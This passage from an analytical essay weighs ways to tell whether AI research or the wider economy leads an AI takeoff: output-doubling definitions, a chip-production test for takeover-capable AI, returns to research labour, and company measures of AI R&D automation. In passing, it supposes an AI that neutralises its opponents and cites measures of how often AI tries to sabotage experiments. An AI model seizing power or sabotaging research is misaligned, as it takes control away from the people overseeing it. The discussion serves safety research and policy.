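| Use of compute | The company, with rough estimates from outside | Within months | A change in customer demand also changes the shares |

The earliest indicators are mostly visible only to AI companies, and the one that is public appears last. Productivity gains at AI companies also have to be compared with gains elsewhere, because a fourfold gain for AI researchers is not evidence that research is leading if accountants and lawyers gain at least as much from AI at the same time.

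### Doublings of world output

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff uses only world output. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At its recent rate of 3%, it takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than any world growth in modern history. He expects this kind of takeoff because a weaker version of a powerful AI should be easier to build and would already be very useful. Annual growth might reach 50% years before it reached 100%.

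AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) compares the definition with historical estimates of world output. There appear to be only two cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, for which records are sparse, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. A fast takeoff would therefore be very unusual, though estimates of output that far back are rough.

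A takeoff can count as fast under this definition even if AI improves gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI starts as a small part of the economy, so it has little effect on the total until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and grows at a steady rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the world completes a four-year doubling about two months before its first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow. If AI's output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins before a four-year doubling is complete, so takeoff is fast.

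Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objects more broadly that growth lags behind better AI, because firms must first build products and start using them. He cares most about when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could easily happen before growth accelerates. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, or AI might improve research tools so quickly that each generation became obsolete before spreading through the economy. The second case is close to the research-first order.

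He compares this with European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850.

Kokotajlo also describes two scenarios in which output could mislead about the speed of takeoff. In one, firms take years to deploy AI, so everyone has plenty of warning, yet growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year once the products arrive. In the other, a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking neutralises its opponents early on. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output accelerates gradually and the takeoff counts as slow.

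He accepts that these arguments are not conclusive. He says Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because companies could turn new AI into products much faster than they could with earlier technologies. The colonial analogy is also loose, since it shows that power can shift before output does but not that AI would shift it that way.

Normal economic growth of 3% a year would not show whether research is leading, because we would expect it both if research were far ahead and if AI were doing little anywhere. But several years of 10% growth before AI could do most AI research would be strong evidence that the economy was leading.

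### The chip-production test

The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen propose a test based on chip production instead of output. They ask whether leading developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI had raised chip production more than tenfold above its long-running trend. If so, the money and chip loops would have contributed relatively little by the time AI became that powerful.

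An increase in AI chip production counts if AI helps make the chips or if its earnings pay for more of them. It does not count if investors pay in the hope of future earnings, or if factories switch from phone chips to AI chips. The second exclusion matters a great deal because switching all of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, to AI would allow nearly sevenfold growth without any new factory. AI accounted for about 15% of that production at the time of the estimate.

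Greenblatt and Mallen chose this test partly because a tenfold increase would be hard to hide. AI companies would depend on suppliers such as ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, and governments would have time to react while the factories were being built. If AI could become powerful enough without the extra chips, fewer people would notice in time or have any influence.

They think it is about 75% likely that developers could do without the extra chips if AI better than top human experts arrives before 2040, and about 60% likely that developers will actually do so. They say that they may revise both figures, and that a threefold increase might be enough to have the same political effects.

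Passing the test would not prove that software had improved itself at an accelerating rate. Greenblatt and Mallen list several other ways it could happen:

- AI gives software research a single boost, which is enough to carry AI past the threshold.
- Developers buy up existing chip capacity.
- Someone finds a new method that makes rapid progress possible for a while.
- The leader has few competitors and can afford to go more slowly.

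The test's result also depends on how long takeoff lasts. In a two-year takeoff, new factories would open too late for AI income to raise chip production tenfold, even if AI had automated much of the economy. In a slow takeoff, automation of the economy would have time to affect chip production. The test is therefore better for detecting whether chips mattered than for showing which tasks AI automated first.

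Takeover-capable AI is also hard to identify. Greenblatt and Mallen define it as AI that would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding at a takeover if nobody else had powerful AI. One critic replied that a leading company might already meet this condition, since a monopoly on future AI would give it an enormous advantage. The response from Greenblatt and Mallen's side conceded that the definition was problematic. To tell whether research or the economy is leading, it would be simpler to measure how far chip production had risen above trend when AI could first do all AI research.

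### Better research or more chips

Faster software progress would be the most direct sign of a software-driven takeoff, but laboratories have been adding chips as well as researchers, which could also speed up software progress. Figures from the discussion of the chip test put yearly growth at three- to fourfold for software efficiency, twofold for quality-adjusted research labour and fourfold for hardware.

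A 3.5-fold gain is about 1.8 doublings. If the extra labour caused all of it, r would be about 1.8, and software progress could keep accelerating by itself. But the same discussion includes a guess that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. After an allowance for duplicated effort, extra labour explains only about a third of the growth in research inputs, and r falls to about 0.6. The same record of progress can therefore put r well above or well below 1. Counting gains in capability, as Davidson and Houlden do, would raise both estimates of r.

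Larger training runs can also make an algorithm look better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the transformer and the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. Someone who measured efficiency only at the larger size would credit researchers with a gain that also needed the extra chips.

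The January 2026 forum post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* grades possible signals by how well they avoid this confusion.

| Signal | Strength |
|---|---|
| AI progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies approach their limit | Strong |
| Studies that separate labour from compute find that extra labour brings compounding gains | Strong |
| Universities or companies with few chips keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong |
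| Methods found in small experiments also work at large scale | Strong |
| Companies keep making up for a shortage of chips with talent | Medium |
| AI coders give engineers a large uplift | Weaker |
| Conceptual or mathematical work proves especially useful for AI | Weak |

Coding uplift ranks low because, once AI does all the coding, its judgement about what to research is likely to be the main limit. Uplift can show that AI is automating research early, but it is weak evidence of whether automated research will keep accelerating. The stronger signals indicate how strong the software loop is, but they would be just as informative if AI had automated the economy first, so they don't show which was automated first.

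The post's author expects some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. But 2030 may be too late for the evidence to be useful if Clark's forecast for 2028 is right.

In the comments, one reader doubted that such evidence could rule out a software-only takeoff. Such a takeoff might depend on an ability that AI could eventually scale up but people cannot, such as inventing new theory at enormous speed. If so, the failure of one generation of AI to start an acceleration would show only that its own abilities were insufficient. The author replied that the first AI systems to do research will probably resemble a large human workforce, so poor returns to human labour should still make us expect a software-only takeoff less. I find this reply convincing for the start of takeoff but less so for later stages.

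More historical data may not resolve the dispute about r. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counts of research papers, a common measure of effort, miss ideas that laboratories borrow from universities and other fields. The post recommends targeted experiments instead. For example, a company could give similar teams the same experiment compute but different numbers of AI agents, and compare how much each team improves an algorithm.

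### What AI companies could record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. About half mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage experiments and which actions it may take without human approval. The six in the table relate most directly to how much of the research AI does and how fast that research progresses.

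| Measure | Possible sign of automation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | AI reaches a fixed score with ever less compute | Bigger training runs can cause some of the gain |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger speedups | Staff stop counting automated tasks as part of their job |
| Researchers' time | Hours move from coding and analysis to directing and checking AI | Company priorities change |
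| Number of researchers | Fewer people do the same research | AI can make the remaining human work more valuable, so staff numbers may grow |
| Use of compute | More of it runs AI inside the company, relative to customers | Demand from customers falls |
| Compute's share of research spending | Spending on compute grows faster than spending on people | Chips become dearer or training runs larger |

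Companies already hold much of this information. They track compute closely to plan training runs, and their accounts record spending on salaries and chips separately. Measuring how researchers spend their time would need new software, perhaps AI that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, which would raise privacy problems.

Of the six measurements, the use of compute may be the most valuable for showing whether research or the economy is leading, because it directly compares AI's work for the laboratory with its work for customers. It is also among the most commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Meanwhile, outside researchers could make rough estimates from company spending, but these would not show in detail how companies use their compute.

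Automation measures can also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks and people do the rest. By Davidson's minimum rule, research goes 20 times as fast. If AI's share rises to 99%, research goes 100 times as fast, unless a shortage of experiment compute holds it back. Yet the recorded share has changed by only four percentage points. Chan and colleagues warn that measures could miss the automation of a last bottleneck, such as choosing the direction of research, and acknowledge that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened.

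Companies may also exaggerate AI's role to attract customers and staff, or understate it for fear of regulation. Shared definitions and outside auditors would help, especially with surveys, since two companies could define "AI-led" work differently.

The safety policies of leading AI companies already contain thresholds for AI research. AI would cross Anthropic's threshold by compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. Crossing either threshold would not by itself show that research was ahead of other occupations in automation.

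Chan and colleagues do not set thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the lack of a clear point at which automation becomes excessive, but notes that Anthropic has since reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development, human oversight and the resources used.

The 14 measures cover only AI research, so they cannot show whether research or the wider economy is leading. Researchers would have to collect matching figures for other kinds of work, for example by asking accountants and insurance clerks the same questions about uplift and recording how much of their working time they spend checking AI's output.
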